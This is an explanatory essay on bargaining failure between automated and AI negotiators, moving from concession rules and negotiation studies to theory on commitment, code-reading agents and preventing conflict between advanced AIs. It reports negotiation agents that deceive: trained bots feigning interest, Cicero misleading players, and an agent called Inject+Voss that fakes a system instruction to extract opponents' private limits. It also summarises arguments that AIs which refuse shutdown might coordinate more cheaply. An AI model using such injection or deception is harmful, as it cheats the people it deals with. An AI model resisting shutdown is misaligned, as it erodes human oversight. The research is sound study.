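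The protocol guarantees that talks will end, but they may end without a deal if neither agent will concede. Rosenschein and Zlotkin had their agents follow Zeuthen's rule, under which the agent less willing to risk a breakdown concedes. If both are equally willing at the last step, both should concede, but each would do better to hold its position while the other concedes. The rule also requires each agent to know the other's utility function.

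In 1998 Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings set out concession rules that don't need this knowledge. The simplest depends only on the clock. For example, if a seller opens at $100 and is willing to come down to $40 by a deadline T, its price at time t is

100 − 60 · (t / T)^(1/β)

The designer chooses β, which determines when the seller makes most of its concessions:

| Time used | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
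|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $98.13 | $70.00 | $47.77 |
| 90% | $64.57 | $46.00 | $41.25 |
| 100% | $40.00 | $40.00 | $40.00 |

A seller with a β of 0.2 barely lowers its price until late in the talks. If it meets a buyer that rises from $40 to $100 with a β of 5, they agree on about $94.50 after 62% of the time has passed. Two agents with a β of 0.2 agree on $70, but only after 87% of the time. With a lower β they would settle closer to the deadline and might miss it. A rule based on the clock is also easy to exploit, because a buyer that recognizes it can wait for the price to drop.

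Imitative rules guard against this by conceding only as much as the other side has. If the buyer raises its offer by 5%, the seller cuts its price by 5%. But two imitators will never start conceding unless at least one of them has an instruction to move first.

When a deal has several terms, an agent also needs to estimate what the other side wants. A common kind of opponent model counts how often the other side changes each of its demands. If a buyer asks for the same delivery date in every offer but keeps varying the warranty, the date probably matters more to it. The seller can then pick, from offers equally good for itself, the one the buyer is likely to prefer. But a buyer can mislead the model by refusing to change a term it doesn't care about.

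Researchers have compared automated negotiators since 2010 in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). In the first contests, two agents had three minutes to settle several issues without knowing each other's preferences. An agent's score was its own average utility across many opponents. This scoring rewards stubbornness as long as enough opponents give way. The 2011 winner, HardHeaded, conceded little until time was nearly up.

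The organizers have since broadened the task. They introduced three-party negotiations in 2015 and added a league in 2019 in which agents run factories and must negotiate both their supplies and their sales. In one league in 2024, the organizers gave each agent its opponent's preferences but not its opponent's reservation value. In 2025, agents in the same league made a series of deals with different partners, and the value of each deal depended on the others.

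### Learning to haggle in words

In 2017 Mike Lewis and his colleagues, most of them at Facebook, trained neural networks to bargain in English. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The networks first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. Some then practised against a network that had only learned to imitate, and learned to repeat whatever had earned them more points.

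The strongest agent also simulated how a conversation might continue before choosing what to write. It averaged 8.3 points out of 10 to an imitator's 4.2, and the two reached a deal in 94% of their talks. People were less tolerant of its hard bargaining and made a deal with it only 57% of the time.

Some of the trained agents learned to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later give it up as a concession. Nobody had programmed them to do this. The tactic works because the opponent infers an agent's preferences from how it bargains, which is also why stubbornness misleads an opponent model.

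Cicero, a system that Meta presented in 2022, negotiated with people in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make private promises that the rules do not enforce. Over 40 anonymous online games, its average score was more than double that of its human opponents. Cicero predicted what the other players would do and chose its own moves. Meta trained it to write messages that matched its intended moves, but it could change its plan afterwards. Peter Park and his colleagues later documented cases in which it misled other players.

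*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) found that when agents played Diplomacy against one another, those that could agree on joint plans did better than those that couldn't, but were vulnerable to agents that broke their agreements. Agents that broke agreements lost much of their advantage when they were punished for it.

### Warm agents and ruthless agents

A language model can negotiate from a few paragraphs of instructions, so nobody has to train a negotiator from scratch. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun et al., 2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 278 people from over 40 countries wrote such instructions. The resulting agents held more than 180,000 negotiations with one another, including some about a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The organizers had a language model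 rate each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own).

Warm agents earned more points than cold ones on average, mainly because they reached impasse less often. In the negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. In a made-up example, an agent that earns 48 points per deal and closes 95% of its negotiations averages 45.6 points, while one that earns 56 points per deal but closes only 75% averages 42.

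Looking only at completed deals may overstate how much warmth worsens an agent's terms. If warm agents reach agreement in difficult negotiations that other agents would have abandoned, and those deals tend to have poor terms, warm agents' average deal will look worse even if they concede nothing extra in their other negotiations.

MIT Sloan's announcement of the published study, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), describes some of the agents. One, called The Art of the Deal, had instructions to win by ruthless tactics, without regard for fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value. Another, Therapist 2.0, had instructions to build rapport like a therapist and then use everything it had learned to get as much as possible. It did well at both reaching deals and claiming value, so an agent can be warm and still firm about terms.

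These results depend on which other agents are competing. The Art of the Deal did badly because its opponents were willing to walk away, sometimes presumably from terms that were better for them than no deal. The same tactics might have won against agents that accepted any gain.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, got its opponents to reveal their private information by sending a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked the opponent to list its offers from opening to final and promised that the answer would stay hidden. An agent that reveals its reservation value is less likely to miss a worthwhile deal, but its principal gets worse terms.

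### Does a high agreement rate show skill?

Nearly all of the 9,840 negotiations in Liang and Xu's supply-chain study ended in a contract, but delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible surplus, depending on how patient the two sides were.

Some of the agreements were mistakes that lost money for one side. The least capable models accepted such contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, mid-level models in 0.6%, and the most capable models in none. Each of these contracts raised the agreement rate, even though the side that lost money would have been better off with no deal.

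The most capable models found the best contracts. Not counting losses from delay, they captured 98.9% of the surplus, compared with 91.0% for the weakest models. Readiness to concede doesn't explain the difference, because the most capable models bargained for longer, averaging 3.25 rounds to the weakest models' 2.75. They seem to have used the extra rounds to search for better terms.

An agreement rate is more informative when agents should refuse some offers. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) studied price haggling using only cases in which some price would benefit both sides, so a pair of agents that accepted anything would have had a perfect agreement rate. Accepting an individual offer could still leave an agent worse off than no deal, and Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept such an offer in 8.9% of the negotiations in which it knew only its own value or cost.

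Agents can overspend even when they know the buyer's limit. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount but committed the buyer to paying $900.

More capable models did not always get a larger share of the surplus. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model negotiate with each other, buyers received an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The most capable Qwen model kept only 27% when it sold to models from the other companies. Wording also affected the split, as the buyer's share with GPT-5 mini rose from 41.9% to 51.3% when the agents could exchange only numbers.

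The patience written into the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the agents' shares that the experiment's deliberate changes could explain. Both agents knew these settings, so the figure doesn't show how much a principal could gain by setting its agent's patience in secret.

Yale University's study of 15,000 simulated negotiations also examined which model does best, but the university's December 2026 announcement, as reported by Newsroom America, did not include the names of the models or the winner.

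### When agents know each other's limits

If private information were the main obstacle, agents that knew each other's values should waste less. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with ten models, including several released in 2026. In most of their experiments, the agents were copies of the same model, instructed to maximize their own gains.

In one experiment, three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price at the same time. The highest bid went with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Each pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In one version, the agents knew the order of the buyers' values and of the sellers' costs. In another, they knew the exact amounts. For several models, the extra information wasted a large part of the possible gains:

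| Model | Gains achieved, order known | Gains achieved, exact amounts known |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The right buyers and sellers still paired up, but their prices often didn't meet. With exact information, sellers run by every model set their prices further above their costs, and buyers run by nine models bid further below their values. Pairs whose prices didn't meet were in much the same position as two players of Nash's demand game who both ask for too much. The lost trades were concentrated in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a large gain, so there was more to compete over.

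The agents in this auction had only one chance to reach a deal. When one buyer and one seller could haggle over six messages, knowing each other's exact values often helped. Erdogan and colleagues scored each negotiation by how evenly it divided the surplus, with 1 for an even split and 0 for no deal. Seven of the ten models scored higher with this information.

Grok 4.7 scored much lower because its deals were very unequal. Its agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but its average score among completed deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17, which is what a split of about 95 to 5 would score. Such a split still wastes none of the surplus. The agent that opened a six-message negotiation also made the last offer, which the other could only accept or refuse. In theory, an opener facing a purely self-interested opponent can hold out for nearly all of the surplus. Grok 4.7 came close to this when it opened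 as the seller, taking 98.7% of the surplus.

In the third experiment, agents bartered two resources. When they knew exactly how much the other side valued each resource, instead of only which one it preferred, GPT-6 Sol's total gains fell from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. In one market, however, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew only which resource the other preferred swapped two units of each, the best trade available. When they knew the exact values, one copy got two units for one, which increased its own gain but reduced the total by a quarter.

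A lower total like this is not necessarily a bargaining failure, because the agent that came out ahead would do worse under the even swap. The auction results are clearer evidence of failure, since a missed sale left both the buyer and the seller with nothing.

Disclosing exact values helped more when good trades were harder to find. With ten resources instead of two, disclosure raised the total gains of nine models and left GPT-6 Sol's almost unchanged. GPT-5.1's gains, for example, rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends partly on how hard it is for the agents to find a good deal and how hard it is for them to divide the gains.

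### What the agents did not know about their principals

In simulations, researchers give each agent exact preferences. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded employees' belongings based on preferences gathered in interviews of less than ten minutes each. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, a mistake that better haggling could not have prevented.

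Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much agents misunderstand their principals. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agent's own ranking ordered 61% of pairs the same way, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

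The agents traded well given the information they had, and the market fell short mostly because they had too little information about their principals. Two agents can reach a deal that neither could improve by its own estimates, even though the two employees they represent would gladly swap books afterwards. That is a bargaining failure for the principals, but it would count as a success if judged only by the agents' goals.

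In Project Deal, people represented by a weaker model got worse prices. Anthropic ran the market four times but carried out only the deals from the first run. In two of the runs, it randomly assigned each employee either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Opus sold a folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so a person with a weaker agent might not notice the disadvantage.

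In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices or to the chance of a sale. Warm and dominant instructions did lead to different results in the MIT competition, but it had over 180,000 negotiations, while Project Deal produced only a few hundred deals, too few to detect a small effect. In Project Swap, too, the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did.

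### What these tests leave out

The stakes were small. Project Deal gave each person a budget of $100, and in the simulated negotiations the money existed only in the prompt. Anthropic also says that it did not make its market especially competitive or adversarial, and that agents working for companies may face very different incentives.

The agents also had no way to bind themselves to a demand and prove it. A principal can tell an agent never to accept less than $60, but the other side sees only a claim that might be a bluff. We therefore learn little from these tests about what happens when both sides credibly commit to incompatible demands. The closest case is the auction, where neither side could revise its sealed price and some of the best models lost more than a third of the possible gains.

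Language models may reach agreement so often partly because developers train them to be helpful assistants and then prompt them to pursue one side's interests. An agent that learned only from its winnings might concede less. Lewis and his colleagues trained agents this way, but they kept the practice opponent fixed because two agents that learned together drifted away from understandable English. Their results show that such an agent can do very well against a more accommodating one, but not how two such agents would bargain with each other.

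## Would sufficiently capable agents always bargain efficiently?

The bargaining failures of today's language models may be temporary. When bargaining fails, both sides lose gains they could have shared, so agents that can remove the causes of failure have a reason to do so. Far more capable agents might therefore always reach a deal.

A similar argument in economics is called the Coase theorem, after a 1960 article by Ronald Coase. If bargaining costs nothing and legal rights are clear, the parties will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds those rights. Suppose a data centre's fans do $40 of harm a month to a neighbour, and quieter fans would cost $25 a month. The data centre will install the quieter fans in either case, but it pays for them if the law forbids the noise, and the neighbour pays if the law allows it.

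In the second case, the neighbour could pay anything from $25 to $40, and the two sides still have to agree on an amount. The theorem assumes that they will, which is most of what an optimist about AI needs to show. The case that AI agents would bargain efficiently therefore depends on abilities that people lack.

### Merging and reading code

One such ability is merging. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared AIs with companies. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and private information will prevent some deals. A merger avoids some of these problems but adds another, because managers and staff have interests of their own. Two AIs could instead build a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it everything they own. They would need to check its goals only once, while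 building it. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

He drew two consequences in a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so people can't count on those laws to protect human property. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it would have trouble merging with one that doesn't, which could make it less competitive.

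Merging solves the enforcement problem, but the agents still have to bargain over the weights, as the owners of Critch's cake-dividing robot would. If A's utility is again its dollars and B's is the square root of its dollars, a merged agent that counts B's utility 10 times as heavily as A's gives B $25 of their $100, and one that counts it 14 times as heavily gives B $49.

Agents that can read each other's code may also be able to enforce deals without merging. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, two such programs get 3 each. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1, so neither gains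 by switching.

That program is brittle, because one stray character in the other side's code makes it defect. Caspar Oesterheld's version from 2019 cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another, until one cooperates outright. Each earlier simulation then copies that move in turn, so both programs cooperate.

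A 2010 theorem by Adam Kalai and colleagues extends this to other games in which no agent has private information. If agents can make conditional commitments and share a source of randomness, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone can be an equilibrium. A bargaining problem has many such outcomes, and the agents prefer different ones.

### Which causes would better technology remove?

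Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, examine whether advanced AIs would still end up in conflicts that all of them would rather have avoided. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the part of that series on causes, builds on Fearon's explanations for war and adds a third:

| Cause | Example | Would better technology remove it? |
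|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | One side fights because it wrongly thinks the other is bluffing about its strength | In principle, if agents can prove what they know and have a reason to do so |
| Inability to commit | One side attacks now because the other will soon be stronger and can't promise restraint | In principle, if agents can bind themselves |
| Miscoordination | Both sides bind themselves to demands that don't fit together | No |

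Clifton argues that the list is complete for agents that maximize expected utility, apart from a few implausible cases. In one, the agents settle into an equilibrium that is worse for both, like two hunters who chase hares separately because each expects the other not to help catch a stag. In another, an agent won't offer to cooperate because it fears the other side will punish the offer.

The argument for completeness relies on Kalai's theorem. An efficient equilibrium exists if agents have no private information, can commit, and can toss a coin over anything they can't divide. Any remaining inefficiency must then come from failing to reach such an equilibrium.

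Partial progress could make conflict worse. An agent whose threats become more believable may make more of them, and some will end in a fight. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finds out that the other has done the same. The agents could still back down if their commitments were less reliable.

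### Disclosing secrets on agreed terms

An agent that can prove a secret may still not find it worthwhile to do so, because the proof can expose something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries on the brink of war. In a version with invented figures, A and B dispute territory worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $10. B would win with a probability of 20% if its army is weak and 60% if it is strong, so a war is worth an average of $10 to a weak B and $50 to a strong one. A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong. A's best offer is $10, which a weak B accepts and a strong B rejects, leading to war. This offer gives A an average of $75, compared with $50 if A offers the $50 needed to satisfy a strong B.

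B could let A's inspectors assess its army, but they would also discover a weak point in B's defences. A now knows only that the weak point is in one of two places. Attacking the wrong place would harm A more than attacking the right one would help it, so A attacks neither. After an inspection, A would attack the right one. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if its army is strong, the two countries fight.

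Conditional disclosure can solve this problem. B admits the inspectors only if A has committed not to exploit the weak point and to accept a division that depends on what the inspectors find. If B gets $12 when it is weak and $55 when it is strong, B is better off in both cases, and A's average payoff becomes $77.25.

Each agent submits a conditional commitment that checks whether the others have submitted the agreed ones. If they have, the commitment discloses the agent's private information and carries out the deal. If another agent hasn't, the commitment withholds the information from that agent and punishes it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents that can commit and disclose in this way can achieve any feasible outcome in equilibrium, as long as each agent expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. This includes efficient outcomes that the Myerson-Satterthwaite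 theorem rules out, because agents that can verify each other's private information don't need to give each other an incentive to report it honestly.

The theorem's assumptions are strong. Agents must be able to prove their secrets but not fake them, check that a commitment is binding, and start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is. The theorem also shows only that efficient equilibria exist, so each agent could still aim for a different one. DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealized standard and note that neither current AI systems nor human institutions meet it.

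One practical obstacle is that an agent that shows its code to prove a commitment may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Another obstacle is that a neural network's commitments may be implicit in millions of parameters, so agents trained by different companies might not be able to read each other's commitments unless the companies had planned for it.

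### Why an agent might choose not to look

DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* considers two AIs, Alice and Bob, that don't face these obstacles. They can make fully credible commitments and have overcome the problem of private information. Each chooses a program to bargain on its behalf, and the programs can respond to each other.

Suppose Alice and Bob are bargaining over $100. Bob could read Alice's program on a trusted server, then choose a program of his own whose demands are compatible with hers. But if Bob reads her program first, he is probably planning to adapt to it, so Alice has a reason to include a clause that demands more if he has looked. If she can't write such a clause, she can watch the server and lock in a high demand once he has read her program.

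Suppose Bob expects to end up with $30 if he looks. If he commits to demanding $60 without looking, he thinks Alice's program has a 60% chance of settling for $40. That gives him $36 on average, so if he cares only about average dollars, he won't look. Alice may reason the same way, in which case both demand $60 and get nothing. If Bob were more cautious, with a utility equal to the square root of his dollars, he would look, because a certain $30 gives him a utility of 5.48 and the gamble only 4.65.

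Bob could instead write a program that starts with a high demand, checks whether it clashes with Alice's, and lowers it if so. This has the same problem, because Alice has a reason to make her program demand more from any program that backs down. Bob may therefore prefer a program that doesn't.

An agent may also protect itself by refusing to learn what the other side has committed to. In DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, Bob might commit to a high demand while Alice is still working on her program, hoping that she will learn of it and give in. If Bob can see that Alice has made herself unable to learn of his commitment, he has less reason to make it. But Bob can do the same, and they are then like Schelling's two bargainers by post, each committed before the other's letter arrives.

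DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how programs that can read each other may still clash. Two AI assistants have to agree on a time for a meeting:

| Slot they agree on | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the first principal thinks the second will submit one of two programs. One always insists on slot 2. The other chooses slot 2 unless it faces a program that always insists on slot 1, in which case it gives in. By insisting on slot 1, the first principal gets 3 from the flexible program and nothing from the stubborn one. By accepting slot 2, it gets 1 from either. Insisting is therefore better if the chance of facing the flexible program is above one third. If both principals believe the other is that likely to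 be flexible, both insist and no meeting takes place. The programs' ability to read each other doesn't prevent this, because both insist regardless of what they read.

DiGiovanni argues that having the option to look first or back down doesn't guarantee compatible demands, because an agent may decide against such caution if it expects to end up worse off for it. He doesn't claim that clashes are inevitable, or that it is always rational to risk one.

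### Would rational agents see the clash coming?

Alice and Bob wouldn't need to look if they were exact copies in identical positions. Alice could infer that Bob would demand whatever she demanded, so she would demand $50 instead of $60. DiGiovanni argues that this reasoning requires very similar decision procedures, which rational agents may not have even if they agree on an ideal theory of decision. Such agents may still model the situation differently, notice different evidence, or take different shortcuts in their calculations.

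Competition may not make agents' bargaining procedures converge either. Many problems have a best method that all sufficiently capable agents might discover, but how well a bargaining method works depends on who is on the other side. An agent that has mostly met opponents who give in may learn to insist on its terms, while one that has met stubborn opponents may learn to compromise. DiGiovanni thinks it is more realistic to expect several clusters of rational agents, with agents accurately predicting only others in their own cluster.

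A related reply is that capable agents will have accurate beliefs, since they can study each other's past behaviour. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that, under certain conditions, rational players of a repeated game learn to play a Nash equilibrium. But Alice has to predict which program Bob will choose this time. His past choices depended on what he believed about other agents, and those beliefs may have changed. His earlier disputes may also have had much lower stakes, or taken place where a court could step in. Alice has to extrapolate from them, and there are many reasonable ways to do that.

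Game theorists usually predict that rational agents will play an equilibrium, and Kalai's theorem guarantees that good ones exist. To reach one, the agents need to predict correctly what the others will do. But Alice and Bob have a reason to avoid the information they need for this, because an agent that gets it first may end up with a worse deal. DiGiovanni knows of no standard argument for equilibrium that takes this incentive into account. He proposes treating the other agent's choice like any other uncertain fact and working out which beliefs about it are plausible.

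Some people expect updateless decision theory to solve the problem. An agent that follows this theory acts on the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows, so it seems to have no need to hurry into a commitment. It can learn about Bob's demand, think for as long as it likes, and still refuse to give in if refusing was the best policy from the start. This would prevent rash commitments, such as those an agent makes before it has thought of an obvious compromise.

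However, updatelessness doesn't make two agents' demands compatible. If Alice and Bob are both updateless, each may decide to ignore the other's demand even after learning it, so they end up acting as if neither had learned anything. Each will insist on its own demand if it originally believed the other was likely to yield, and nothing ensures that their original beliefs match. An agent must also convince the other side that it is updateless, or the other may still try to pressure it.

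These answers show that clashes are possible, but not how common they would be. Gambling on $60 makes sense for Bob only if he thinks Alice is more than 50% likely to yield. If clashes happened often, agents would learn to expect them and make more modest demands. This learning should work well for agents that bargain thousands of times over small sums, but it can't help much in a one-time dispute with enormous stakes.

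DiGiovanni thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Greedy demands are usually riskier than fair ones, because fewer opponents will accept them. In his research agenda, he also considers it likely, though not certain, that advanced AIs will adopt arrangements that make conflict less damaging. He still objects to the idea that intelligence alone guarantees a good outcome.

### Limits of time and computation

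AI systems may face serious disputes before they have the abilities that the optimistic case requires. Clifton points out that an AI might become able to start a destructive conflict well before it can inspect another AI or design a trustworthy successor. In that period, it might be little better than people at proving its intentions. Even an AI that could build a more transparent successor might put off the work if rivals were using the time to get ahead.

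*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that hidden information and commitment problems are especially likely in a conflict between AI and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. AIs that don't understand each other well would have some of the same difficulties.

Some obstacles to efficient bargaining might remain however capable the agents become. A very complex AI civilization's willingness to fight could depend on so many factors that other agents could learn it only by simulating what the civilization would do in many situations. They might lack the resources to run those simulations, or be unable to confirm that they had the right inputs.

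### Agents that do not mind conflict

The optimistic case also assumes that conflict is bad for everyone involved. Clifton describes two kinds of agent for which it might not be. A spiteful agent acts as though it wants the other side to do badly. An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. If an agent prefers conflict to every deal that the other side would accept, the conflict isn't a bargaining failure, and better bargaining wouldn't prevent it.

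Clifton thinks such extremes unlikely, but milder versions also make agreement harder because they leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting. In a dispute over $100 with the same odds and costs as A and B's fight over the painting, any split giving A between $30 and $70 suits both. If each also counts every dollar the other gets as a 50-cent loss to itself, each prefers fighting to any share below $43.33, and the range of acceptable splits shrinks from $40 wide to $13.33. If each counts the other's dollar as a full dollar's loss, only the even split remains.

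Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own points to make an opponent lose more. An AI that learns from people's choices might also acquire a willingness to fight that those people would not endorse on reflection.

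## What could prevent bargaining failure among advanced AI systems?

Different causes of bargaining failure need different remedies, and a remedy for one cause can make another worse. For instance, a method that makes it easier to bind an agent to a deal also makes it easier to bind it to a demand. Most of the proposals so far have not been put into practice.

### Agreeing on a rule in advance

If agents would clash because they follow different rules of fairness, their developers could choose compatible rules beforehand. Stefan Torges argues for this in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs. In his view, developers can't safely leave the choice to their systems, because any rule favours one system over another. The systems would have to bargain over the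 rule, and they could fail at that too.

Developers can agree on a bargaining rule more easily than their agents can, because they don't yet know which position their agents will be in. Suppose two developers must choose between Nash's rule, which would give A $66.67 of the $100, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which would give it $61.80. A prefers the first rule and B the second. But a developer that thinks its agent is equally likely to end up in A's position or B's expects $50 from either rule and nothing if the agents clash, so it cares only about choosing the same rule as the other developer. Torges adds that people tend to care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about enlarging their share of a huge gain, which should also help developers agree.

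This advantage shrinks as developers learn more. A company whose agents mostly sell to hurried buyers, for example, may already be able to guess which rules would favour it.

Developers could agree on training rewards, on instructions for the people who rate an agent's behaviour, or on written guidelines for high-stakes bargaining, since they can't simply install a rule in a neural network. AI companies already publish guidelines for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is central to training the company's models, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public commitments about both training and behaviour. DiGiovanni suggests that developers could include strong norms of impartial bargaining in such a document, in a form that outsiders can audit.

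Impartiality alone would not prevent every clash, because two agents could follow different impartial rules, such as Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. The document would have to name one rule or a procedure for choosing. If the procedure were a coin toss between the two agents' rules, A would get $64.24 on average. But if A's developer switched to the utilitarian rule, which gives A $99.75, that average would rise to $80.78. Developers would therefore also need to agree on a list of acceptable rules, as in the norm-adaptive policies that Stastny and colleagues tested.

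A published rule also doesn't prove how an agent will behave. Anthropic warns that its models may not always live up to its constitution, so a rival would want to test the models before relying on the constitution.

Competition could prevent developers from reaching an agreement. Torges compares their choice to Bach or Stravinsky. If one developer is clearly ahead, it can choose first and the others will adapt, because a clash would hurt them too. In a close race, both may commit before seeing the other's choice. If they release new systems repeatedly, each may accept some clashes now in the hope that the other will give way later. A developer could avoid clashes by building a system that accepts any efficient deal, but other systems would exploit it. Antitrust law may also restrict what competitors can agree on.

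Developers could instead build one system together, which would remove the bargaining between their systems. The developers would still have to bargain over the shared system's goals, and running a joint project is expensive. Torges knows of no case in which rivals merged to solve a coordination problem. Rivals usually agree on a technical standard instead.

### Proof, mediators and audits

Verifiable disclosure addresses the problem of private information, and DiGiovanni and Clifton showed how agents could make disclosure conditional on a promise not to exploit the information. If neither side wants to reveal its information to the other, both could give it to a trusted mediator. An AI mediator might run in a secure enclave, which is hardware designed to hide its contents even from the machine's owner and to prove which program it is running. Each side would submit its reservation value.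 The mediator would announce either a price or that no deal is possible, then delete everything else.

The enclave keeps the agents' limits secret but doesn't give them a reason to report those limits truthfully. If the mediator sets the price halfway between the two reported limits, it is running a double auction, in which both sides misstate their limits and some worthwhile deals fail. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem implies that no other pricing rule would fully solve this while the reports are unverified. Letting the mediator read the agents' instructions isn't enough, because a principal can write a false limit into them. The mediator needs evidence that is hard to fake, such as audited accounts or an inspector's findings.

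A mediator may be more useful when nothing is hidden. By proposing a single deal, it gives both sides something to coordinate on. But if the two sides expect one mediator to favour even splits and another to favour Nash's solution, they may disagree about which mediator to use.

AI agents could make their promises more credible by letting auditors check them. An agent's promises could sit in ordinary software around its neural network, where an auditor can read them, provided that the code the auditor reads is the code that will run. Better tools for interpreting networks might eventually make promises inside the network verifiable too. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the mechanisms that advanced AI systems could use to bind themselves and describes their practical problems.

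Small gains in credibility may do more harm than good, a warning that Clifton bases partly on unpublished modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Dutta's model of uncertain commitment shows a similar pattern. The equilibrium in which both agents demanded $65 changes as follows when commitments become more reliable:

| Chance that an agent can't back down | Each agent demands | Risk of impasse | Each agent's average |
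|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50.00 | 0% | $50.00 |
| 10% | $55.00 | 1% | $49.50 |
| 30% | $65.00 | 9% | $45.50 |
| 45% | $72.50 | 20% | $39.88 |

The risk of impasse becomes avoidable only above 50%, so developers who improve commitment technology gradually might pass through a dangerous stage before they get the benefits.

### When may an AI system bind itself?

To prevent AI systems from making incompatible commitments, Clifton suggests a manual for their overseers on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage and which to discourage. The manual would be meant to stop early systems from locking in a disastrous commitment before they or their overseers had thought it through, and it wouldn't have to solve the theory of bargaining to do this. For example, it might recommend discouraging a system from committing irreversibly while it still has time to learn more.

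An agent that is cautious about making commitments can get a worse deal. Suppose two agents are splitting $100, each can demand $60 or $40, and one developer forbids its agent to commit first. If the other agent commits to demanding $60, the cautious agent is left with $40. Each developer would therefore like its rivals to follow such rules more strictly than it does.

An overly broad ban can also block useful commitments. In his research agenda, DiGiovanni imagines a developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. An AI can make threats less harmful by starting to care about something trivial, so that others threaten that instead of what its principal cares about. If a war had left no humans to give approval, the ban would prevent this change. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for such cases.

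A fallback agreement takes effect only if the agents' demands are incompatible. In the simplest kind, the agents promise to try a second bargaining procedure if the first fails, and a third if the second fails. The later procedures can fail for the same reasons, and the agents may demand more at the start because they expect another chance to bargain.

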